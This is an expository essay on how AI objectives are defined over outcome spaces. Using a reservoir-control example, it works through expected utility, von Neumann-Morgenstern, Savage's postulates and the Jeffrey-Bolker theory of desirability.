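# What an AI Objective Is Defined Over: Savage, Jeffrey-Bolker and the Choice of Outcome Space

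## What is an outcome space, and why must an objective have one?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule for telling better from worse. Engineers usually write it as a function that returns a number, and they build or train a system so that its choices increase that number. Economists and philosophers have long studied such functions as utility functions, which represent how much an agent (anything that deliberates and acts, whether a person or a program) values something. Every function has a domain, the set of inputs it accepts, so whoever writes an objective has to decide what it assigns numbers to. These might be entire possible worlds, the results of actions, statements, records of sensor readings, or pieces of text. An objective's outcome space is the set of things to which it assigns its basic values.

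The word "basic" is needed because most of an agent's values come from other values. The textbook chapter *Utility* gives the example of someone who wants a hammer to hang a picture. They want the hammer because they want to see the picture on the wall and believe a hammer will get it there. If they lost that belief, they would no longer want the hammer, but they would still want to see the picture on the wall.

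### The reservoir

Suppose an AI runs a reservoir and must decide tonight whether to release water or hold it. The chance of rain is 0.3. If the AI releases water, rain leaves the level normal and dry weather leads to a drought. If it holds the water, rain causes a flood and dry weather leaves the level normal. The water authority that owns the reservoir scores a normal level at 8, a drought at 2 and a flood at 0.

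| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | normal level: 8 | drought: 2 | 3.8 |
| Hold | flood: 0 | normal level: 8 | 5.6 |

The columns are states, meaning ways the world might be that the agent does not control. The rows are acts, and each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a state is, or how strongly the agent expects it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For release that is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8, and for hold it is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. An AI that maximises expected utility therefore holds the water. It would release the water only if the chance of rain were above 3/7, about 0.43, where the two acts tie.

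The basic values in this table are 8, 2 and 0, and the values 3.8 and 5.6 follow from them. None of these numbers has to measure pleasure or welfare. *Utility* uses the word "utility" for whatever motivates the agent, and allows the numbers to come from a stipulated goal. A company's board, for instance, might take its utilities from the aim of raising shareholder value and its probabilities from shared information, and neither has to match what any single director wants or believes. The authority's scores for the reservoir also come from a stipulated goal.

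### What the numbers could attach to

The table assigns its basic values to outcomes. An engineer could instead assign values directly to the acts, 5.6 to hold and 3.8 to release, but these would only work for one night. If tomorrow's chance of rain is 0.6, release is worth 5.6 and hold only 3.2, so the engineer has to rewrite both numbers even though nobody's view of how bad a flood would be has changed. Utilities on outcomes stay the same when the probabilities change, which is a good practical reason to value outcomes and derive the value of acts from them.

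Almost anything can count as an outcome. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of decision under uncertainty is the standard one in economics, defined a consequence (his word for an outcome) as "anything that may happen to the person". His examples in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) include money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. The same event can also be a state in one decision and an outcome in another. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) gives the example of flooding in low-lying areas, which is a state for someone buying a house there, who can only guess whether it will happen, and a consequence for the people who make environmental policy. Similarly, the reservoir AI treats rain as a state and flood as an outcome, but a resident downstream who is deciding whether to move the car would treat the flood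 as a state.

Outcomes could also be complete worlds, each of which settles every fact. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes, and argues against, a common version of this idea in which a world is a full physical configuration of the universe and the utility function assigns each configuration a number. Outcomes this detailed leave out nothing of value, but the function then has to identify what is valued from a physical description. If the universe consists of quarks and the objective concerns beauty, the function has to contain a beauty-detector. A reservoir objective of this sort would take the position of every water molecule as input and have to determine which arrangements amount to a flood.

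Propositions offer a way to avoid that labour. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the level is normal on Friday", and philosophers often model it as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. *Utility* argues that the real object of a desire is a state of affairs, even though we usually speak of wanting things, such as tea or a concert ticket. Someone who wants tea would not be satisfied by owning a cup of tea locked in a safe. If we assign values to propositions, "it rains", "the AI opens the gates" and "the valley floods" are all inputs of the same kind, and where we draw the line between act, state and outcome is a matter of convenience.

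The last candidate is the history, an hour-by-hour record of what the system observed and did, such as gauge readings and gate commands. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a system on a numerical reward, usually works with something close to this. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* contrasts this approach with utility on worlds, which can depend on facts that the agent never observes. The difference matters when an instrument fails. For example, a gauge stuck at "normal" during a flood produces an excellent history of readings even though the world is in a bad state.

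### Where the numbers come from

So far the scores 8, 2 and 0 rest only on the authority's word. Decision theorists start from preferences rather than numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), to prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or more choice-worthy. These comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If there are finitely many options, these two conditions guarantee that some set of numbers reproduces the ranking.

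But a ranking alone is not enough to run a reservoir. If the score for drought changes from 2 to 7, the authority's order stays the same, with a normal level best and a flood worst. Hold is still worth 5.6, but release is now worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.3, so the AI should open the gates. The same ranking is therefore consistent with opposite acts, and something has to determine how much worse a drought is than a normal level.

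The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between gambles can supply this, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later arrived at a simpler version. If a flood scores 0 and a normal level scores 8, we can score a drought by offering the authority a choice between a drought for certain and a lottery that gives a normal level with some chance and a flood otherwise. We vary the chance until the authority is indifferent. If it is indifferent at one quarter, a drought lies a quarter of the way up the scale, at 2. If it is indifferent at seven eighths, its engineers should write 7. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the procedure to making a thermometer, where the zero and the unit are chosen by convention and every other value is then determined. Ratios mean nothing on such a scale. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures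 are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Likewise, it is meaningless to say that a normal level is four times as good as a drought. Adding 10 to all the scores changes the ratio from 8 : 2 to 18 : 12, but the AI still holds the water.

This way of measuring assumes that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern justified that assumption with a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described in terms of probability and utility. The probabilities in their theorem are given, because the options are lotteries with stated chances. The theorem covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes. Its first two axioms are that preferences over these lotteries are complete and transitive. The third, continuity, is that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery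 between A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth, independence, is that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option C. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) describes that function as unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that it can be multiplied by a positive number and have a constant added, but any other change would stop it from representing the same preferences by expected utility.

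People have doubted both of the added axioms. Continuity seems to imply that one should accept some small chance of death for the sake of ten dollars, which many would refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. That seems right, and it applies to dams too, since nobody can run one at zero risk of failure. Independence is harder to defend, because in the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate it and see nothing wrong with doing so. The theorem itself establishes only that a certain function fits the agent's preferences. People often also conclude that this function is what the agent really values, but that is a further premise, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists it separately in its statement of the argument for maximising expected utility.

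The theorem takes the set of outcomes as an input. Someone has to specify "flood, drought, normal level" before the axioms can apply, and the axioms don't determine whether those are the right three outcomes.

The stated chances are also an input, and they are rarely available outside casinos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but still has to judge whether they apply to this summit on this day. The reservoir AI has the same problem with its 0.3. Economists call a choice with known chances choice under risk, and a choice without them choice under uncertainty. Several theories handle uncertainty by starting from preferences alone and deriving both probabilities and utilities from them. Two of these, Savage's and Jeffrey's, start from different outcome spaces. Savage put axioms on preferences between acts and kept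 outcomes strictly separate from states. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized, placed acts, states and outcomes in a single collection of propositions and valued each proposition by the ways it could come true.

### A domain that is too generous

If an objective is defined over the richest available domain and can depend on anything at all, the claim "this system maximises a utility function" loses its content. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, drawing on the AI researcher Rohin Shah, explains that whatever an agent has done, some utility function rates exactly that history above all others. If the reservoir AI opens and shuts its gates at random all night, it still maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the resulting history and 0 to every other.

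A utility function over a smaller domain rules out more behavior. Suppose an AI releases water when the chance of rain is 0.3 and holds it when the chance is 0.6. Some utility function over histories fits this behavior, but none over the three water levels does if a normal level ranks above both flood and drought. Under that ranking, releasing becomes more worthwhile as rain becomes more likely, so an AI that prefers to release at 0.3 must also prefer to at 0.6. An observer can therefore identify the mistake without knowing the exact utilities.

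*Utility* makes a parallel point about people. No pattern of behaviour can by itself violate the principle of maximising expected utility, since a person could always have a basic desire to behave in just that way. The chapter does not count this as a defect, because scientists generally test a hypothesis together with background assumptions, and some of these are very safe, such as that players at a world chess tournament want to win. Fixing an outcome space is an assumption of the same sort, and the designers of an artificial system can make it deliberately.

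They then have to decide how finely to describe the outcomes. "Normal level" appears in two cells of the table, one reached by releasing water and the other by keeping it. An objective that scores both as 8 leaves out any effect the release had on the farms below the dam. Splitting the entry in two fixes this, but there is always another distinction to draw, and each one needs a score. Descriptions also change over time. An AI that learns to model groundwater may find that "drought" now covers several quite different conditions, and the old score of 2 doesn't determine what each of them should get. Values that do not exist yet are a harder problem. If holding the water back year after year creates a wetland, people who have no opinion about it now may come to care about it, and the authority's table has no row, column or number for what they will want.

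## What does Savage's theory assign value to?

Savage's theory assigns basic values only to outcomes. States have probabilities but no utilities, so in the reservoir problem rain is neither good nor bad in itself. We calculate an act's utility from its outcomes. So far we have assumed the probability of 0.3 and the utilities of 8, 2 and 0. But Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts meet certain conditions, those preferences alone determine how probable the agent thinks each state is and how much it values each outcome.

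### Acts as functions

The theory starts with a set of states, exactly one of which is the true one, and a set of outcomes. An event is a set of states. If we split rain into drizzle and downpour, "it rains" becomes an event with two states. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Releasing the water is the function that assigns a normal level to rain and a drought to dry weather. The theory includes nothing else about an act, so two gate settings that led to the same outcomes in the same states would be one act.

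Savage assumed that the agent can rank all such functions, even those it could not carry out. Bradley, borrowing a term from the philosopher John Broome, calls this the rectangular field assumption. Two states and three outcomes allow 3 × 3 = 9 functions, but the AI can choose only two of them tonight.

| If it rains (0.3) | If it stays dry (0.7) | Expected utility | |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 8.0 | constant act |
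| drought | normal | 6.2 | |
| flood | normal | 5.6 | hold |
| normal | drought | 3.8 | release |
| normal | flood | 2.4 | |
| drought | drought | 2.0 | constant act |
| flood | drought | 1.4 | |
| drought | flood | 0.6 | |
| flood | flood | 0.0 | constant act |

Constant acts give the same outcome in every state. Savage needs them because preferences in his theory are between acts, so he has to translate any comparison of outcomes into a comparison of acts. "The AI prefers a drought to a flood" means it prefers the act that gives a drought in any weather to the act that gives a flood in any weather. *Great Expectations. Part I* justifies including the other odd rows on the grounds that we can question an agent about any pair of functions.

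### The postulates

The table goes from numbers to a ranking. Savage's theorem goes the other way, and it starts from a ranking that satisfies six postulates, P1 to P6. (He added a seventh to cover acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.)

P1 requires the ranking to be complete and transitive, now over all nine rows, including the seven that the AI cannot choose.

Under P2, the sure-thing principle, an outcome that two acts share in some event should not affect which act the agent prefers. Holding the water and the act in the row above it both give a normal level in dry weather, but if it rains, one gives a flood and the other a drought. The AI prefers the act that gives a drought in rain, which is worth 6.2, to the other, which is worth 5.6. If both acts gave a drought in dry weather instead of a normal level, they would be worth 2.0 and 1.4, and the AI's preference would be the same,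 as P2 requires. The principle lets us say what an agent prefers given rain, and value an act one state at a time. Allais's choices violate it for the same reason that they violate independence.

P3, state neutrality, requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whichever event occurs, except for null events, which the agent is certain will not happen. If the AI prefers a drought to a flood, it must do so both given rain and given dry weather. P3 gives each outcome one place in the ranking, but it settles only the order. A flood could still be much worse in one state than in another, in which case economists call the utility state-dependent.

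The remaining postulates turn preferences into probabilities.

### From bets to probabilities

Suppose the AI can choose between two bets on the weather. The first gives a normal water level if it rains and a flood if it stays dry. The second gives a normal water level if it stays dry and a flood if it rains. The AI prefers the second bet, which it values at 5.6, to the first, which it values at 2.4. Since the prizes are the same in both bets, the natural explanation is that the AI thinks dry weather is more probable than rain. Savage went further and defined "more probable" in terms of such preferences.

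The definition works only if the size of the prize doesn't matter, and P4 guarantees this. If the AI would rather bet on dry weather than on rain when the prize is a normal level, it must also prefer the bet on dry weather when winning brings a drought and losing brings a flood. In the table, the drought bet is worth 1.4 on dry weather and 0.6 on rain. P5 requires the agent to prefer some act to some other, because nobody can learn anything from the bets of an agent that is indifferent to every prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is a little awkward for the definition, since someone who didn't care about anything could presumably still think dry weather more likely than rain.

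So far the bets only put events in order of probability, and not every such order can be represented by numerical probabilities. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) mentions a counterexample from 1959 with only five states, in which "more probable than" obeys all the usual rules but no probability function matches it. A ranking can also fit more than one probability function. The ranking of our nine acts, for example, fits any chance of rain between 1/4 and 3/7, even with the utilities fixed at 8, 2 and 0.

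P6, non-atomicity, removes both problems. If an agent prefers one act to another, P6 requires that we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act's outcome in just one of them, to anything at all, leaves the preference unchanged. Our two-state table fails this test. The AI prefers hold to release, but putting a flood in the dry column of hold lowers its value from 5.6 to 0. We can fix this by adding coin tosses to the description of the states. Two tosses have four equally likely results, so putting a flood there only when both land heads lowers hold's value by 5.6/4 = 1.4, to 4.2, which is still above release's 3.8. Acts closer in value need more tosses, and since P6 applies to every pair of acts, there must be infinitely many states.

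With fair coins, we can measure an AI's probability for rain as finely as we like. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If the AI would rather stake a prize on rain than on any 307 of them, but not on any 308, its probability for rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Savage's own proof uses P6 instead of coins. He used it to divide the states into larger and larger numbers of nearly equal parts, and showed that exactly one probability function fits the agent's comparisons.

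Once events have probabilities, an act with finitely many outcomes is in effect a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities. The full result is that, if preferences satisfy the postulates, there is exactly one finitely additive probability P over events, and a utility u over outcomes, unique up to a positive affine transformation, such that the agent ranks every act f by

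U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s),

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s and the sum runs over all the states. "Finitely additive" means that the probabilities of incompatible events add up when there are finitely many of them. According to Gaifman and Liu, Savage did not require this for infinitely many events, because he thought a rational agent need not understand mathematics that advanced.

### Smoking and other acts that change the odds

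The formula uses the same P(s) for every act. It therefore goes wrong if the agent's choice affects which state is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is someone who enjoys smoking, is deciding whether to quit, and divides the states by how long she will live. Suppose her utilities are these:

| | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | 2 |
| Quit | 9 | 1 |

Smoking is better by 1 in both columns, so it has the higher expected value whenever the probability of a long life is the same for both acts. But smoking lowers that probability. If her chance of a long life is 0.5 if she smokes and 0.8 if she quits, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and quitting is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. She should quit, but the sure-thing principle, which compares acts column by column, wrongly favors smoking.

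Savage's theory can handle the case if she chooses different states. The columns can describe how her body would react to smoking, which smoking doesn't change, instead of her lifespan. But states like this can be hard to find. Bradley's example is health insurance, which may make people who buy it less careful about their health. To restore independence, we would have to describe the states by all the genetic, environmental and historical factors that connect buying a policy with falling ill. The reservoir AI avoids this difficulty because its gates don't affect the weather. But if the columns described how much water farmers use, and farmers planted crops that need more water whenever the AI released more, its actions would affect the states, just as smoking affects lifespan.

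The Stanford Encyclopedia presents a more serious difficulty. Savage wanted to derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but to set up the table properly, we must already know one of those beliefs, namely which states the agent thinks are independent of its acts. The philosopher Allan Gibbard accepted this and added the missing beliefs as explicit conditions. His agent must be certain that its acts make no difference to which state obtains, and certain what each act would lead to in each state. The theorem then no longer rests on preferences alone. James Joyce, discussing the proposal in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, thinks this is appropriate because he sees no reason why the rules of rational belief should reduce to rules about preference. I think he is right, at least for artificial systems, because designers can often inspect or specify what a system predicts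 without offering it bets.

### Acts that nobody could perform

The rectangular field assumption also requires the agent to rank impossible acts. Savage illustrated his theory with a man finishing an omelet, who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One possible outcome is a good six-egg omelet. Gaifman and Liu observe that, since every outcome has a constant act, the man must rank an act that produces this omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. He can probably imagine such an act, but he must also take it seriously enough to compare it with an ordinary option such as washing a saucer. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't determine the weather, but an agent in a theory like Savage's must still have a preference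 about the gamble.

One might hope to avoid the strangest acts by describing outcomes more carefully, but this makes things worse. Suppose floodwater ruins fields that heavy rain has already soaked, but saves the crops in dry weather. The authority then prefers a drought to a flood if it rains, and a flood to a drought if it stays dry. That violates state neutrality, and the obvious remedy is to split "flood" into "flood after heavy rain" and "flood in dry weather". The argument then runs as follows:

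1. State neutrality requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state it thinks possible.
2. If the state affects how good an outcome is, the description of the outcome must therefore mention the state.
3. The rectangular field assumption pairs every outcome with every state.
4. So the agent must rank acts that are contradictory, such as one that yields "flood after heavy rain" in the dry state.

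Describing outcomes in more detail makes more acts contradictory. With the original three outcomes, none of the nine acts is contradictory. Splitting "flood" by weather gives four outcomes and sixteen acts, seven of which pair a flood with the wrong weather. If we also split "normal level" and "drought", 27 of the 36 acts are contradictory. With ten kinds of weather, and every outcome specifying one of them, only one act in ten billion is coherent.

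The sure-thing principle also gives us a reason to describe outcomes in more detail. Someone who makes Allais's choices may say that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain prize. We can account for this by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain prize" as a separate outcome, but then Savage's theory needs an act that yields it in every state, even when no certain prize was offered. Coarser descriptions would make the postulates implausible, and Savage's proof fails if we exclude such acts.

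### Can an agent rank the impossible?

A modest defence is that the extra acts do no harm. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) argues that we can always add hypothetical options without changing how the agent ranks the original ones. Completeness is often defended in a similar way, on the grounds that people who lack preferences about some things could extend the ones they have without becoming inconsistent. Joyce denies that this excuses constant acts, since a reasonable agent might regard them as impossible. The objection has some force, because thinking harder can fill a gap in someone's preferences but won't reveal how good a wet-weather flood would be in dry weather.

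Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, offers a bolder defence, on which preferences about impossible choices can be meaningful. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Dreier's argument, which concerns Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying home. This looks like a cycle, but Maurice explains that staying home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and not when he could have gone to Rome. Dreier would ask him whether he prefers staying home, with Rome as the alternative, to going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because mountaineering would then be the alternative. But if he says yes, he cares about what he is turning down and his preferences are rational, whereas they are not if he had just failed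 to notice the cycle.

Mamou replies that this test gives the wrong results. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she gets homesick in Rome whenever she knows that she could have stayed home. Her choices seem reasonable, but she fails the test because she loves skiing and has no special fondness for staying home. He also imagines Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than she loves skiing, so she passes. Mamou doesn't think that passing is enough to justify her choices. He thinks the justification should come from how she feels about Rome compared with staying home, whereas the test depends on how she feels about staying home compared with mountaineering.

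Even if Dreier is right about Maurice, Savage needs something stronger. Maurice can stay home when the alternative is Rome, and he can go mountaineering, but he can't face a choice between the two. Savage's theory also includes acts that are impossible on their own, such as one that yields "flood after heavy rain" in dry weather. If Dreier's defence extends to these acts, it saves the whole theorem without changing any postulate, but the theorem then relies on answers about preferences that no actual choice could confirm. Designers who write the probabilities and utilities into an AI by hand don't need those answers, since the formula gives a value to contradictory acts as easily as to any others. But they also can't use the theorem to show that the numbers came from anyone's preferences.

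Gaifman and Liu instead change the theorem to require only two constant acts, which the agent must not rank equally. For the reservoir, these could be "drought in any weather", which the AI could bring about by draining the reservoir, and "normal level in any weather", which it could bring about if it could see the weather before setting the gates. The agent's preferences among bets with these two outcomes as prizes determine all its probabilities. The outcomes also set the utility scale, with drought at 0 and a normal level at 1.

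Any other outcome only has to be feasible, which means that some act yields it in an event that the agent thinks possible. "Flood after heavy rain" is feasible, because the AI can get it by holding the water. We can find its utility without the AI having to consider a wet-weather flood in dry weather. We start with an act that gives this flood if it rains and a drought if it stays dry. This act is worse than a drought whatever the weather. We then replace the drought with a normal level in part of the dry event, chosen by coin tosses, and enlarge that part until the AI is indifferent between the modified act and a drought whatever the weather. If that happens when the part has probability 0.1, the flood's utility u satisfies 0.3u + 0.1 × 1 = 0, so u is −1/3. On the authority's scale, where a drought is 2 and a normal level is 8, that is 2 − 6/3 = 0, the same score as before.

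Gaifman and Liu's version covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. Savage resisted that restriction because he thought the argument for it would also show that infinite sets are irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his main purpose was philosophical, and that real decisions involve finitely many options and outcomes anyway. The restriction seems minor, and their version also needs a much smaller collection of events than Savage's. More worryingly, it still needs two constant acts, whose outcomes must each be equally good in every state. If the weather affected the value of everything the authority cared about, it would not have even these two. The agent must also still rank bets on any event, such as "normal level if the dam has a hidden crack, drought if it doesn't". That bet is not contradictory, but nobody could arrange it without already knowing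 about the crack, so Broome's complaint about causally impossible gambles still applies.

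## What does the Jeffrey-Bolker theory assign value to?

The Jeffrey-Bolker theory assigns value to propositions. "The AI holds the water", "it rains" and "the valley floods" each have a value and a probability. Jeffrey, who set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, called the value of a proposition its desirability. We can think of it as how good the agent would find the news that the proposition is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and the theory assigns it value in the same way as a proposition about the weather.

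### Jeffrey's formula

Most propositions can come true in several ways. "The AI holds the water" is true if the AI holds it and it rains, and also if the AI holds it and the weather stays dry. These two possibilities form a partition of the proposition, because exactly one of them must occur if it is true. For any partition p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of a proposition p, Jeffrey's formula is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

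Here P(pᵢ | p) is the conditional probability of pᵢ given p, or how probable pᵢ is assuming p is true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, with likelier ways counting for more.

The gates don't affect the weather, so the probability of rain is 0.3 given either act, and the formula gives the same values as Savage's, 5.6 for holding and 3.8 for releasing. The two formulas give different results when the probabilities of the states depend on the act, as they do for the smoker. Jeffrey's formula uses her chance of a long life given each act, so it gives quitting the higher value without her having to find a different set of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the theory's distinct advantage, because the agent can describe a decision as she sees it.

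The value also doesn't depend on which partition we use. Suppose the sky will be cloudy with probability 0.6, and it rains on half of all cloudy nights but never on clear ones. Holding the water under a cloudy sky is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, and holding it under a clear sky is worth 8. The average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6 again, even though "the AI holds the water under a cloudy sky" still leaves the water level open. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and argues that every reasonable theory of choice must have it.

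Rain, which had no utility in Savage's theory, has a desirability in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory that depends on what the AI expects to do. If the AI thinks it equally likely to release and to hold, rain is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 and dry weather is worth 5. If its probability for holding is 0.9, rain is worth only 0.8 and dry weather 7.4, because holding the water turns out well if the night is dry and badly if it rains.

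The proposition "the AI releases or holds" has a desirability too. If the two acts are equally likely, it is 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 4.7, and if holding has probability 0.9, it is 0.1 × 3.8 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.42. The ranking of the two acts stays the same, because we calculate the desirability of each act by assuming that the AI performs it, however likely that was beforehand.

Some philosophers find it odd that an agent should have probabilities for its own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes such an agent as assessing its options from a third-person perspective, and calls this arguably a weakness, though perhaps one without consequence. A more definite problem arises when the agent is certain what it will do. If the AI is sure that it will hold the water, releasing it has probability zero, and the conditional probability of rain given release is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.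 Jeffrey replied by distinguishing the agent's desirabilities before it decides from those afterwards. Joyce objects, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, that an agent that is sure of one act still can't compare the acts it has rejected, as people often do when they justify a choice. A reservoir AI might likewise need to explain that it held the water because that was better than releasing some, which was better than emptying the reservoir. Joyce's solution is a kind of conditional probability that is defined even when the condition has probability zero.

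### Which propositions must the agent rank?

Bolker's version of the theory requires the agent to rank every proposition in a complete atomless Boolean algebra except the impossible one. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not", so if it contains "it rains" and "the AI holds", it also contains "it rains and the AI doesn't hold". It is complete if it also contains the result of joining infinitely many mutually incompatible propositions with "or". It is atomless if we can always split a possible proposition into more specific possible ones. We can use coin tosses for this, as with Savage's P6, since "it rains" divides into "it rains and the coin lands heads" and "it rains and the coin lands tails".

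The theory does not rank the impossible proposition, because there is no way for it to be true and so nothing to average. This removes the contradictions that were a problem for Savage's theory. For example, "a flood after heavy rain, in dry weather" describes the impossible proposition, so the AI doesn't have to rank it.

The bet on the hidden crack would give a normal level if the dam has a crack and a drought if it doesn't. The algebra contains a proposition that resembles this bet: "the dam has a crack and the level is normal, or it has no crack and there is a drought". But this proposition could be true without anyone arranging for the crack to control the water level. To value it, the AI weights the two possibilities by how likely it actually thinks they are. Broome explains that other theories combine prospects into gambles by attaching probabilities or states to them artificially,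 whereas in this theory prospects keep their own probabilities. Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

### Bolker's theorem

Like Savage's theory, the Jeffrey-Bolker theory has a representation theorem. The theorem requires the ranking of propositions to be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that a proposition ranked strictly between two others stays there if we add or remove a small enough possibility. The theorem also has two less familiar axioms.

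Under Averaging, if an agent prefers one of two incompatible propositions to the other, "one or the other" must rank strictly between them. If it is indifferent, all three must rank equally. "The AI releases or holds" is therefore always worth more than 3.8 and less than 5.6. Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but requires much less, because it covers only the mixture that the agent's own probabilities produce, rather than mixtures in any proportion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Averaging doesn't directly conflict with Allais's choices.

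Averaging also explains why the theory must exclude propositions with probability zero. If releasing had probability zero, "the AI releases or holds" would be as good as holding, even though it should be worse.

Impartiality is a way of testing whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose the reservoir ends up at a normal level if the AI releases water and it rains, or if the AI holds water and it stays dry. Both cases are worth 8. If the AI holds water and it rains, there is a flood. Adding the flood to the first case gives the proposition "it rains", and adding it to the second gives "the AI holds". The flood lowers the value of both, and lowers it more when the case it is added to is less probable. So if the AI is indifferent between "it rains" and "the AI holds", it must consider the two normal-level cases equally probable.

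We could also run the test with a drought. Adding it to each of the two ways gives "the AI releases" and "it stays dry". Impartiality requires both tests to give the same answer, so an AI that is indifferent between rain and holding must also be indifferent between releasing and dry weather. The AI is indifferent in both tests when its probability for holding is 0.3. Rain and holding are then each worth 5.6, and releasing and dry weather are each worth 3.8.

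Jeffrey admitted that Impartiality has little appeal of its own, and wrote that it "is there because we need it". Broome points out that we can explain the axiom only by assuming that the agent already averages values by probability, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect.

Bolker's existence theorem is that if a ranking of such an algebra meets all these conditions, there is a probability measure P and a second measure V such that the agent ranks every proposition A by

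Des(A) = V(A) / P(A).

V is a measure, which means that it adds up over incompatible propositions. Unlike a probability, it can be negative. Broome suggests thinking of V as a convenient construction, the product of desirability and probability. The following numbers assume that the AI is equally likely to release and to hold.

| Proposition | P | V | Des = V/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and rain | 0.15 | 1.2 | 8 |
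| Release and dry | 0.35 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Hold and rain | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold and dry | 0.35 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Release | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Hold | 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Dry | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Release or hold | 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The last five rows follow from the first four. For example, "rain" combines the first and third rows, so its P is 0.15 + 0.15 and its V is 1.2 + 0. The theorem instead derives P and V from the ranking, although other pairs of measures usually fit the same ranking equally well.

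Bolker, a mathematician, began studying such rankings in the hope of proving theorems relevant to quantum mechanics. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) presented his result to philosophers. His much later paper, *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, separated what the two main axioms contribute. Averaging and continuity alone guarantee a function J(x, A) with two properties. For any fixed number x, its value for a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of its values for each. For any fixed proposition A, it rises with x and equals zero at exactly one point, which is A's desirability. Impartiality holds if and only if some such function has the form J(x, A) = x · P(A) − V(A). For "release" in the table, this is 0.5x − 1.9, which is zero at a desirability of 3.8. Without Impartiality, every proposition still has a desirability,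 but it may not be possible to explain it as a probability-weighted average.

In *The Logic of Decision*, slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honor, Bolker (1998) compared Impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This is awkward because the theory is supposed to do without gambles. But it still avoids the main complaint against Savage, since the agent never has to rank a prospect that it thinks impossible.

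### Are any values basic?

Broome argues that even the scores 8, 2 and 0 in our table depend on beliefs, though they looked like basic values. One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone wants that swim depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp. If they do get cramp, they might drown, so the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on another probability, and so on.

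The same is true of the reservoir. Suppose a normal level is worth 9 to the authority if the turbines run and 4 if they fail, and they fail with probability 0.2. Then a normal level is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. If the authority learns that the probability of failure is 0.5, a normal level is worth 6.5, even though the authority still cares about the same things. The 9 is presumably also an average, since running turbines are worth more when people need the power.

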